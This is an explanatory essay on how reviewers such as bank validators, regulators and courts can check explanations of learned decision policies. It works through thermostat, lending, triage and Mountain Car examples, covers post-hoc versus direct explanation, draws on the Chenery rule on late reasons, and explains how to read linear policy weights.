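# Post-hoc Explanation and the Institutional Review of Nonlinear Decision Policies

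## What is a learned decision policy, and what counts as explaining its actions?

A decision policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next, such as giving a drug dose, setting a credit limit or issuing a steering command. A policy is learned when an algorithm, rather than an engineer, has set the details of the rule from data or by trial and error. Many such policies need to satisfy a reviewer, meaning anyone with the authority to examine, approve or overturn their decisions, such as a bank's model validator, a regulator, a court or a safety certifier. Reviewers want to know why a policy acted as it did. Sometimes the rule is simple enough to serve as the explanation. Otherwise, somebody has to run a separate method on the finished policy to produce an explanation. This explanation is usually approximate, and it is unclear whether an approximation gives reviewers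 what they need to do their job.

### A learned thermostat

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, trained controllers to heat and cool a simulated building. Every 15 minutes the controller receives six numbers: room temperature, outdoor temperature, humidity, wind speed, solar radiation and the number of people in the room. Each number is a feature, and the six together are the state. (An and colleagues use "state" only for the room temperature, the one feature the controller can influence, but the wider sense is more common.) The action is a pair of whole-number setpoints, one from 15 to 23 °C for heating and one from 21 to 30 °C for cooling. The policy is the rule that maps the state to the action.

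Training needs a measure of success, and the reward supplies it: a number that scores each step. For the thermostat it has roughly the form

r = −w·E − (1 − w)·D

where E stands for energy use and D for the number of degrees by which the room lies outside a comfort range, 20 to 23.5 °C in winter. While people are in the building, w is 0.01, so a room one degree too cold costs 0.99 and a unit of energy costs only 0.01. When the building is empty, w is 1 and comfort drops out altogether. Reinforcement learning is the name for training that searches for a policy with the highest total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. One run from a starting state to an end point is an episode. An and colleagues simulated the month of January, which at four decisions an hour comes to 2,976 actions.

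A policy differs from a one-off prediction because its actions affect the states it has to act on next. Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) includes a toy formula that values a house from its floor area, number of rooms and a score for its postal code. The valuation doesn't change the house. A thermostat's action changes the room, and the changed room is part of the next state. An and colleagues describe a room that is half a degree too warm while the weather is cooling the building fast. Using the lowest setpoint for 15 minutes can push the room below the comfort range, even though it looks like the right correction, and the policy then has to deal with the cold room it caused. An action can therefore look wrong alone and right as part of a sequence, or the reverse, and the log that a reviewer inspects contains only the states that the policy's earlier actions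 led to.

A prediction becomes a policy when someone acts on it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model of pneumonia deaths that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the hospital's records, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If the hospital had used the scores for triage, asthmatic patients would have received less of that treatment, and the prediction would have stopped being true.

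### Linear, tree and neural policies

Cut the thermostat down to three features, room temperature T, outdoor temperature O and number of people N, and to two actions, heat or off. A linear policy scores an action by a weighted sum of the features. With invented weights:

```
score = 42 − 2·T − 0.1·O + 0.5·N
heat if score > 0, otherwise off
```

A tree policy reaches its action through yes-or-no tests on features:

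```
if N = 0: heat if T < 16, otherwise off
if N > 0: heat if T < 21, otherwise off
```

A neural policy passes the features through units, each of which takes a weighted sum and, in the commonest design, replaces a negative result with zero. Later units combine the results of earlier ones. This one has two units, a and b, where a working network has hundreds or many more:

```
a = max(0, 21 − T − 0.1·O);  b = max(0, N − 0.5·T + 8)
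heat if 1.5·a − 0.8·b > 0.5, otherwise off
```

When there are more than two actions, a linear policy computes a score for each and takes the action with the highest score. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) contains such a policy for a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. The policy computes three scores, each a weighted sum of the car's position and speed plus a constant, so nine numbers describe it completely.

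"Linear" means that a given change in a feature always has the same effect on the score. In the linear thermostat, one more person adds 0.5 to the score, whatever the temperature. Only the score is linear, since the action still jumps from heat to off where the score crosses zero. The neural thermostat is nonlinear. At 20 °C, the first two people don't change the score and the third lowers it by 0.8, while at 16 °C the first person lowers it.

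The tree is also nonlinear, because warming the room from 15 to 17 °C switches the heating off if the room is empty and changes nothing if someone is there. Yet anyone can read the tree in a few seconds. Whether a policy is linear doesn't determine whether a person can read it. A weighted sum of ten thousand features is linear, but no one could understand it as a whole.

### Direct and post-hoc explanations

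A direct explanation of an action is the computation that produced it, or something that follows exactly from that computation. For the tree above, "the room was empty and not below 16 °C, so the heating stayed off" is a direct explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. It may be a feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the output (SHAP is the best-known method); a counterfactual, which is a changed input for which the policy would have acted differently; or a surrogate, which is a simpler model fitted to imitate the policy. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that even when a surrogate imitates the policy well, the explanation it gives is of the surrogate rather than the policy.

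By this definition, a neural policy also has direct explanations. Someone can print every calculation that leads from the state to the action, and the printout will be exact. But hardly anybody could use it, which is why people turn to post-hoc methods for networks.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation, such as one path through a tree or an attribution for last night's setpoint, accounts for one action in one state. A global explanation, such as the complete tree or a surrogate for the entire network, accounts for the whole policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, adds explanations of a sequence of actions, which fall between the two. These matter for policies in particular because a tenant may well ask why the heating ran from five until eight in the morning, and explaining any single setpoint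 would not answer that question.

How much a local explanation of one action reveals about other actions depends on the policy. A linear policy uses the same weights in every state, so an explanation of one action already contains most of what there is to know about the others. A common local explanation for networks that process images is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can yield a very different map.

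### Two senses of simulatability

"Readable" needs a stricter definition if reviewers are to rely on it. Lipton proposes simulatability, meaning that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton notes that this can mean two different things for trees, because a tree can grow very large while the route from its top to any one answer stays short. A reviewer may therefore be able to compute a single action by hand but not read the whole policy.

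Counting shows how far apart the two can be. For a thermostat that chooses among nine heating setpoints using six features, we can compare a linear policy and a modest network with the tree that An and colleagues fitted for Pittsburgh. That tree has 1,199 nodes, 599 of which are end points that hold a setpoint.

| Policy | Work for one action | Size of the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 multiplications | 63 numbers |
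| Tree, from An and colleagues | about 10 comparisons, if the tree is balanced | 1,199 nodes, each a test or a setpoint |
| Neural, two layers of 64 units | 5,056 multiplications | 5,193 numbers |

At ten seconds per multiplication, a person with a calculator needs nine minutes for the linear policy and fourteen hours for the network. Following one path through the tree takes about a minute, perhaps longer on some paths, since An and colleagues set no limit on its depth. That estimate does not include reading the whole tree.

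An and colleagues call their trees fully interpretable because each node compares one feature with one threshold. This supports the claim for a single path, but much less for the whole tree. When they ran an automated check on all 1,646 paths in their tree for Tucson, they found that 88 broke the basic rule that a room already too cold must get a setpoint above its current temperature. A reviewer who had correctly followed a few of the other paths by hand would have seen no sign of these failures.

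For linear and neural policies, the two senses vary together because every weight takes part in every action. Lipton concludes that no class of model is inherently readable. A deep enough tree or a wide enough linear model can be less transparent than a compact network, and the two-unit network above is easier to understand than the Tucson tree. Kohler and colleagues rewrite every policy as the same kind of simple step-by-step code, then measure both senses using the time a computer needs for one action and the size of the policy in bytes. They concede that policy interpretability has no agreed definition.

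### Three meanings of "why did it do that?"

Suppose a hospital uses a linear version of the pneumonia model for triage, a patient with asthma is sent home, and someone asks why. They might be asking about the computation, meaning which features and weights led to this action. The answer is that the negative weight on asthma pulled the risk score below the threshold for admission. They might instead be asking how training made that weight negative. It did so because the records came from a hospital that treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, and more of them survived. Or they might be asking whether sending the patient home was justified. It was not, because the low risk in the records depended on the aggressive treatment that a patient sent home does not receive.

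The direct explanation here is complete and exact, but it covers only the computation. The weight does not show how doctors treated patients in the training data, or what a hospital owes someone with asthma. Reading the weight does help a reviewer see where to start asking questions, which is valuable, but the reviewer has to look elsewhere for the other answers.

Even an explanation of the computation behind an action can be partly unsatisfying. An and colleagues tested an earlier type of controller that picks its setpoints using random sampling. At the same time step and under the same weather, it had a better than 10% chance of choosing 22 °C, the highest setpoint observed, and a better than 10% chance of choosing 15 °C, the lowest. A truthful explanation of why it chose 15 °C has to include the random sampling.

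Explaining a policy's actions by how it was trained requires evidence about the training. Milani and colleagues classify such explanations separately from those that identify the features behind a single action. One method in this category finds the recorded experiences whose removal would most change the policy's estimates of future reward. Others split the reward into named parts, such as comfort and energy, to show which part favoured an action. For linear models fitted to labelled data, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, so the data and the chosen measure of error determine the weights. Lipton calls this advantage algorithmic transparency, and in 2016 saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

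The distinction between computation and justification is the easiest to lose, and official definitions do not always preserve it. The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* separates a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a "justification", which gives sufficient grounds for choosing it without any assumption about the actual causes. Under the draft's definition, an explanation may express either. A paragraph of good reasons for refusing credit would therefore count as an explanation even if none of those reasons played any part in the refusal. Some existing systems come close to this. Milani and colleagues describe methods that learn from people's written explanations of actions and then produce similar text for a machine's actions, and they caution that the results can be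 plausible without being valid.

### Opposite definitions of the same two words

The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" do little to clarify these distinctions, because public bodies use them in opposite ways. In *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means in context. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this usage with a car's warning light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. The EDPS instead uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for accounting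 for particular decisions to the people who use the system, with post-hoc methods if necessary. A printout of the thermostat's full decision tree would therefore fall under explainability for NIST and interpretability for the EDPS.

Practitioners lean towards the European sense. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study, participants in 10 of 15 interviews took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its internals. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Broniatowski quotes, instead distinguishes interpretable models, whose constrained form makes them useful or true to their subject, from explainable ones, which rely on a second, post-hoc model. ISO/IEC drops the distinction and uses "explainability" for everything. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that the literature still uses the terms inconsistently. NIST is revising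 its framework, so its definitions may change.

A developer's promise of an "interpretable" policy means very little until the developer and the reviewer agree on a definition. From here on, "explanation" means any account of why a policy acted. A "direct" explanation is the policy's own computation, and a "post-hoc" explanation is the product of a separate method. "Readable" means simulatable, either for one action or for the whole policy.

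## Why must the reasons given to a reviewer survive challenge?

Suppose a bank's policy refuses a loan to an applicant who earns €3,000 a month. The bank explains that repayments on existing debts take up 45% of the applicant's income, and that the policy refuses anyone above 40%. An applicant who accepts the refusal has little further use for this reason, except perhaps to improve a later application, but a reviewer who receives a complaint can use it in several ways.

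The reviewer can check whether the reason is true of this decision. The bank's record should show repayments of €1,350, and the policy should refuse again when rerun on that record. It should approve if repayments are below €1,200, and if it doesn't, something else caused the refusal. The reviewer can also apply the reason to similar cases. If the bank approved other applicants at 45%, the reason is incomplete or the bank treated somebody wrongly. The reviewer can dispute one element of the reason, such as €300 of repayments on a loan the applicant paid off last year. Without them the share falls to 35%, and the bank's own rule requires it to withdraw the refusal. The reason also helps to assign responsibility, because the person who failed to delete the old loan and the person who chose the 40% limit answer for different mistakes.

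These steps stop working if the reason describes something other than the policy. If the bank uses a neural policy but took the 40% rule from a surrogate, the applicant could prove that the old loan is gone and the surrogate would switch to approval, yet the policy could still refuse. Leonelli (2026) argues more generally in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that anyone who challenges a post-hoc explanation is challenging an approximation of the model.

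### Five requirements

The reviewer's tasks imply five requirements for a reason. Different combinations of these requirements recur in the literature on explaining and contesting decisions, but no single source sets out all five.

| Requirement | What the reviewer can then do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| True of the actual computation | Rely on the reason at all | The surrogate approves where the network refuses |
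| Reproducible by someone else | Check the reason without trusting the explainer | A second analyst uses other settings and finds other factors |
| Consistent across like cases | Apply the reason to other people | Two nearly identical applicants get the same refusal for different reasons |
| Open to dispute | Correct one element and see what follows | "Your overall profile" contains nothing anyone could correct |
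| Intelligible | Finish the work in the time available | The reason is a printout of 5,193 network parameters |

Explanations must first be true, because consistency and openness to dispute are worth little without truth. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that people want explanations in order to contest a decision or do better next time, and that a false explanation helps with neither. Leonelli stresses consistency, since some post-hoc methods give very different explanations for almost identical inputs even when the prediction stays the same. For Leonelli, openness to dispute means that an affected person can examine the reasoning behind a decision, identify a specific point of disagreement and base a challenge on it.

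Making an explanation of a network easier to understand often makes it less accurate. A full printout of the network is accurate but too complex for a reviewer to understand, and a short surrogate model may misrepresent the network. Much of the disagreement about post-hoc methods is about how much accuracy a reviewer can give up for a short, understandable reason.

A reason that meets all five requirements may still not settle whether the decision was acceptable. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) argue that contesting a decision means assessing whether the decision and its explanation are permissible under the organisation's governance framework. The policy could have applied the 40% limit exactly as stated, and the limit could still break the bank's lending rules. A good reason also doesn't determine who has to answer for a mistake. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs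 for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that people subject to such decisions wanted help understanding the decision, support in contesting it, and responsibility to fall on the right party. An explanation method can contribute to the first, but the other two depend mostly on the institution.

For learned controllers in particular, Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define accountability as the existence of "a supportive basis for decision-making". Their example is a tumour treatment that doctors can support with the good outcomes of earlier, similar patients who received it. They built a controller that works this way. For each candidate action, it looks for a small set of recorded cases whose weighted average reproduces the present situation. It applies the same weights to the outcomes of those cases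 to estimate how well the action would turn out:

estimated value = w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + … + w_C·v_C

where each v is the outcome of one past case and the weights w add up to 1. The controller discards any action for which no mixture of past cases comes close enough, then takes the remaining action with the highest estimate.

The cases determine the controller's action here, so showing them to a reviewer explains it directly, and consistency with earlier cases is part of the design. The weak point is the measure of similarity, a learned function that typically consists of the inner layers of a neural network. A doctor who thinks the chosen patients were not much like the current one can say so, but can't find the step in the network that went wrong.

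### Cooperative and adversarial settings

How strictly a reviewer should apply these requirements depends on what the explainer stands to gain. Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative when everyone involved wants the same thing. This is true of developers debugging their own model, and largely true of a company building a skin cancer tool and the doctors who will use it. An approximate explanation can be very useful in such settings. If it misleads the developers, they lose some time and have every reason to notice. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even approximations can improve users' working understanding of a system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. It adds that they can help clinicians justify their decisions, which is a harder case because a clinician may have to justify a decision to a patient who is suing.

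In an adversarial setting, the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. The standard example is a bank that refuses a loan to someone who suspects discrimination. The bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it benefits from giving one that looks harmless. It can do this without lying. Bordt and colleagues found in experiments that different methods, and different settings of the same method, give different explanations of the same decision, so the bank can choose among several defensible explanations.

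They also explain why trust in human experts doesn't carry over. We come to trust experts by testing their explanations over a long period, and experts who want to keep that trust have a reason to be accurate. A loan applicant gets one explanation and can't test it. By the same logic, a regulator who returns to the same bank every year is better placed than the applicant, if the regulator can run tests.

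Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. To check whether the explanations are related to the policy, the examiner must be able to feed inputs to the policy and see the outputs. But an examiner who can do that can test for discrimination directly. This is a good argument against relying on explanations that the bank has selected. It does not rule out post-hoc methods, since Bordt and colleagues accept that the examiner's own tests may resemble some of them, as long as the examiner designs and runs those tests.

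Many reviews are partly cooperative. A bank's model validator and the team that built the model both want it to work, but the team also wants approval this quarter. A manufacturer and a safety certifier both want to avoid crashes, but only the manufacturer loses money when the certificate is late. Since a reviewer usually can't tell in advance which interest shaped an explanation, applying the standard for adversarial settings is safer.

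### What the law does with late reasons

US administrative law has long dealt with self-interested explainers, and its main rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Between 1937 and 1940, the managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred stock while they were steering its reorganisation through the commission. The commission found no fraud but made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest, saying it was merely applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. The commission's lawyers then offered a better reason, that its long experience with reorganisations had taught it how much power managers hold in them. The Court refused to uphold the order for that reason because the commission had not relied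 on it when it acted.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the US Supreme Court applied the rule to a much larger decision. In 2017 the department's acting secretary ended a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. Her only reason was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in that explanation, her successor added that the programme was at least legally questionable and that there were policy reasons to end it. The Court disregarded both additions. An agency may explain its original reason more fully, but to rely on new reasons it must make a new decision. Otherwise, the Court warned, the people affected can't respond in time, the public can't tell real reasons from convenient ones, and litigants and judges end up chasing "a moving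 target".

The same thing can happen with a learned policy. If a bank explains a decision only after someone complains, and can choose the explanation method, an applicant who rebuts one list of factors may receive another. The legal remedy also works fairly well here. The bank can fix the method, its settings and any comparison data in advance, store the explanation with each decision, and give up the right to replace it later.

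The parallel is weaker than it seems because "post hoc" has different meanings in law and machine learning. In law it refers to when a reason is given, and the Court wrote that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". In machine learning it refers to an explanation produced by a method separate from the policy, so an attribution that a program computes in the same second as the action is still post-hoc. A late explanation of a policy may also be accurate. Unlike an official's deliberations from 2017, a policy can be rerun if the bank has kept the exact version, the applicant's record and any random numbers the policy used. An explanation that correctly describes this computation a year later resembles the fuller account of the original reason that the Court allows. Timing still matters for policies, but mainly because delay gives an interested party the chance to choose which explanation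 to give.

Reasons given at the time of a decision can also be false. Lawfare notes that the Court had found a year earlier that the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was a pretext.

The *Chenery* rule also protects agency discretion. Congress gave certain policy judgments to agencies, and a court that upheld an agency's order on a new ground would be making the agency's judgment for it. Where this concern is absent, the law often accepts substitute reasons. An appeal court affirms a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, and *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) observes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. A neural policy has no discretion for a court to protect, but the people who deploy it do. Somebody at the bank chose the 40% limit for reasons that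 existed at the time, and the rule fits that choice much better than it fits the network's arithmetic.

Winning on these grounds may not change the outcome. The commission reconsidered the managers' case, reworked its rationale and reached the same result, which the US Supreme Court upheld in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947).

### Is tested performance enough?

One objection is that reviewers should care about whether a policy works, and that reasons are a distraction. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials later showed that they were wrong. On this view, a reviewer should demand trials of the policy on the specific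 task, forbid other uses and keep measuring performance after deployment. If reviewers insisted on a readable policy that missed more disease, more patients would die, so some authors call the preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) is a response to that charge.

The objection is right that a good explanation can't replace a trial. But the aspirin example only supports doing without a theory of how the drug acts in the body, and a reviewer of individual decisions rarely needs one. Doctors who lacked that theory could still say that they gave a particular patient aspirin because the patient was in pain and aspirin had relieved pain in others. A colleague could check that reason or dispute it by pointing out that the patient had a bleeding ulcer.

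A trial also measures performance across a group, whereas a complaint concerns one person. Knowing that a policy is right in 95 cases out of 100 doesn't help anyone find the other five. An out-of-date debt in one applicant's file would hardly affect the bank's measured accuracy, but it would decide that applicant's case.

Reviewers also have to decide what to test. The pneumonia model that scored asthmatic patients as low-risk was accurate on the hospital's records but would have been dangerous in triage. Defenders of performance testing can fairly reply that the hospital would have been testing the wrong task, and that a trial of triage would have exposed the problem. But that trial would have sent asthmatic patients home, whereas anyone who read the model's weight on asthma could have raised the alarm beforehand. Testing is even harder for learned policies, because records collected under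 an old policy may contain few of the situations that a new one creates.

How far good performance can justify relying on an unexplained policy seems to depend on who makes the final decision. Blackman and a co-author review the arguments on both sides in medicine and find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but they don't extend it to every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. That distinction seems right, because a doctor can treat an unexplained risk score like a laboratory result, weigh it against other evidence and give reasons for the treatment, whereas nobody does that weighing when the policy itself sets the dose.

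### Do machines face a double standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) review evidence that much human decision-making has serious transparency problems. They worry that we hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because we overestimate how well people can explain their own. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) give the examples of judges evaluating defendants, recruiters choosing candidates and physicians making diagnoses without explaining how they reached their conclusions. Three experiments they describe suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms.

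Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the argument into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill attacks the second, which looks like the weaker one. If loan officers are opaque, that may be a reason to ask more of them. A bank may also be able to replace a neural network with a readable decision tree, an option it doesn't have with employees. If the tree works as well, the opacity of employees is no argument for keeping the network.

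There may also be good grounds for treating algorithms and people differently. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. Scale is one plausible reason. Bordt and colleagues cite the European Commission's concern that a single hidden bias in a system handling tens of thousands of university admissions would affect all of them, whereas human assessors tend to make different mistakes. Some defenders of lighter standards reply that algorithms are more accurate than people, but *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, cautions that "more accurate" is an important qualifier that needs clear evidence.

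The legal cases suggest a different answer to Zerilli and colleagues. The officials in *Chenery* and *Regents* were human, and the Court still rejected their late reasons. Institutions that review important decisions test people's accounts of their own thinking. They make people commit to reasons in writing, compare those reasons with the record and sometimes overturn the decision. Asking the same of a policy is not a double standard. It might well be a double standard, though, to ask for complete insight into how a network forms its output, since no one could give the equivalent for a judge.

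A contribution to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, proposes that public agencies keep the existing human standard for decisions made with AI support. The agency would explain each decision in ordinary language and stay fully responsible for it, however it reached the result, so nobody could blame the software. But an official who has only a network's output must find the reasons elsewhere. If the official composes them to fit the output, they are the kind of after-the-fact reasons that US courts reject. The human standard may therefore be harder for a neural policy to meet than it first appears.

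### What it takes to overturn a decision

Understanding a decision and overturning it are different aims, and Schmude and colleagues (2025) consider the connection between them underexplored. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the most exact account so far, distinguishing contesting a decision from recourse, in which people accept the decision and look for a way to change their circumstances.

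Freiesleben and colleagues use p(x) for the true probability that an applicant with features x will repay, and τ for the lowest probability the bank will accept. Given those features, the correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ. The bank doesn't know p and can't be certain of x, so it uses a model's estimate of p and the features on file. A decision is contestable if it differs from the one the true probability and true features would give. They judge the bank by its own standard and leave aside whether τ is fair, which people may also want to dispute.

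They then ask whether common post-hoc explanations can show that a decision is wrong in this sense, and prove that the explanations are insufficient even when the person using them has sound intuitions about lending. For example, a counterfactual explanation might show that a bank refused an applicant with an income of €30,000 but would have approved the same applicant at €30,200. If such similar cases deserve the same decision, the bank has made an error, but the error could be the approval at €30,200. The applicant has shown that one of the two decisions is wrong, but not which one, and that isn't enough to get the loan.

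Any policy that approves some cases and refuses others needs a boundary, so it is easy to find nearly identical cases with different outcomes, and some of those differences in outcome are justified. A lender may approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Treating like cases alike therefore requires a view about which differences matter.

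A feature attribution has a similar problem. Suppose it indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances. That looks absurd, and if the attribution is accurate enough, the model's probabilities must be wrong for some applicants similar to this one. They may still be right for this applicant, or wrong by too little to change any decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can do more. One is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves many arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, so a bank could have ended up with any of many models that perform about equally well. If 70 out of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve, at least 30 of them are wrong, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. This disagreement is a strong reason to re-examine the decision, although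 it does not show which group is right. Unanimity would not prove much either, since all 100 models may share a mistake.

A false entry in the record, like the repaid loan, is more decisive. If the applicant can prove the correct value and the policy approves the application with that value, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own policy. To make such challenges possible, Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data the institution used about them and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

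Sometimes the relevant facts were never among the model's features. If a school's software flags a student for cheating, for example, the student might produce early drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But institutions seldom have a model that can process whatever a person brings, so somebody has to judge the drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data protection law arguably entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. The EU's highest court has already applied that law to credit scoring.

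None of the three requires a readable policy. A reviewer can correct a record and rerun a neural policy as easily as a linear one. Readability helps earlier, when the applicant has a file with dozens of entries and doesn't know which to check. If a tree policy refused the application, the path that led to the refusal contains every entry that could have affected it, whereas any entry in the file might have affected a neural policy's refusal.

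## What can a reviewer read directly from a linear policy?

The linear policy that Kohler and colleagues print for the underpowered car is small enough to audit on one page. The car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. Its state has two features, position p and velocity v. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the documentation for this test problem, position runs from −1.2 to 0.6, with the flag at 0.5. Velocity runs from −0.07 to 0.07 and is negative when the car is moving left. The highest of these three scores decides the action:

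```
left  =  0.969·p − 30.830·v + 0.575
coast = −0.205·p + 22.592·v − 0.630
right = −0.763·p +  8.237·v + 0.054
```

Only the differences between the scores matter, since adding the same amount to all three would change no action. Reading one line alone can therefore mislead. The score for "right" rises with velocity, which suggests that a car moving fast to the right gets a further push that way. But the score for coasting rises almost three times as steeply, and at high speed coasting wins. To compare a push to the right with a push to the left, we subtract one line from the other:

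right − left = −1.732·p + 39.067·v − 0.521

### One action, worked through

Suppose the car is at −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, and is rolling left at 0.02.

| Part of the score | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Position | −1.732 × −0.5 | +0.866 |
| Velocity | 39.067 × −0.02 | −0.781 |
| Constant | | −0.521 |
| Right minus left | | −0.436 |

The total is negative, so left scores higher than right. Coasting scores lower still, so the policy pushes left. The position term favours a push to the right, but the velocity and constant terms outweigh it.

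The same equation shows what would have changed the action. At this position, the total reaches zero when v is about −0.0088, so the velocity would have to be at least 0.0112 higher for the action to flip to "right". If the velocity stayed the same, the car would have to be 0.252 further left. A reviewer can calculate both counterfactuals from the policy's weights, without search or approximation.

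This account meets the five requirements for a reason about as well as any account could. It is true because the policy adds up these same terms. A second analyst with the nine printed numbers and the two readings will get the same result after a few multiplications. The weights are the same in every state, so similar cases get similar reasons. Anyone who disputes the velocity reading can substitute another. If the true velocity was −0.005, for example, the total becomes +0.150 and the policy pushes right.

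### The same rule in every other state

Setting the difference to zero and solving for velocity gives the boundary between left and right for all positions at once:

v = 0.0133 + 0.0443·p

Left scores higher than right below this line, and lower above it. Gymnasium starts every episode with the car at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. Over that range, the boundary runs from a velocity of −0.0133 to −0.0044, so zero velocity is always above it. Coasting scores highest there only at speeds close to the maximum, so the policy starts every episode by pushing right. Two substitutions are enough to prove this for infinitely many starting states.

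A reviewer who reads the whole policy can also see that it never pushes right beyond a position of about 0.41. Coasting scores higher than pushing right when v is above 0.0476 − 0.0389·p, and this line crosses the first one at that position. On the last stretch before the flag, the policy coasts if the car is fast and pushes left, away from the flag, if the car is slower than about 0.032. This is odd, and a reviewer who checked only a few dozen actions from the valley floor would never have seen it. The weights are not enough to determine whether it is a fault.

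### Units and zero points

How much an input can affect the decision depends on its range as well as its weight. The weight on velocity is 23 times the weight on position, but velocity varies over a range of only 0.14, and position over 1.8. Across their full ranges, velocity can move the difference between right and left by 5.5, and position can move it by 3.1. The weights also depend on the units. If the programmers had recorded velocity in thousandths, its weight would be 0.039, far smaller than the weight on position, and the car would behave exactly as before.

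The same thing happens with real data. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, fits a linear model of wages to a 1985 US survey. Union membership ranks highest by raw weight, but age, experience and education rank highest once the tutorial multiplies each weight by how much its feature varies.

The overall size of the weights is also arbitrary, since doubling all of them, including the constants, changes no action. *Stochastic Treatment Choice with Empirical Welfare Updating* (2022), which studies linear rules for deciding who gets a treatment, therefore scales the weights so that their squares add up to one, giving each rule a single set of weights.

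Even an exact contribution depends on where zero is. On Gymnasium's scale, position zero is about halfway up the right-hand hill. If we measure position from −0.5 instead, position contributes nothing in the worked example, the constant becomes +0.345, and the total is still −0.436. "Position contributed +0.866" is therefore correct only for Gymnasium's choice of zero. Comparisons between two states don't depend on that choice. Moving the car from −0.5 to −0.6 adds 0.173 to the difference wherever zero is, so a reviewer gets a more reliable answer by asking why two cases came out differently than by asking how much each feature mattered in one of them.

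### Correlated features

In the wage model, age is almost exactly education plus experience plus six years. Raising the weight on age and lowering the other two to match therefore hardly changes any prediction, so the data can't determine how to divide the effect among the three. When the scikit-learn tutorial refitted the model 25 times on different parts of the data, the weights on age and experience had opposite signs each time. The weight on experience varied much less after the tutorial dropped age from the features.

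A reviewer can therefore read opposite reasons from two versions of a policy that choose the same action in nearly every case, and each reason is true of its own version. An applicant who is told that age counted in her favour might be told the reverse after the next retraining, even though the outcome is the same. The choice of features has a similar effect. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

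A feature can also have a large weight without containing any information about what the model predicts. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a two-feature example. One feature is a signal plus a disturbance, and the other is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1. The second feature's weight is as large as the first's, even though the second contains no signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

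Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a medical version in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease affects blood pressure and is unrelated to age, but blood pressure also rises with age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rises by half a unit a year and the model computes risk as pressure − 0.5 × age. A 40-year-old with a pressure of 130 and a 70-year-old with a pressure of 145 both score 110. The weight on age removes the effect of age from the blood pressure reading, and deleting it would make older patients look sicker than they are. Someone reading the weights might instead conclude that the model treats old age as a sign of health.

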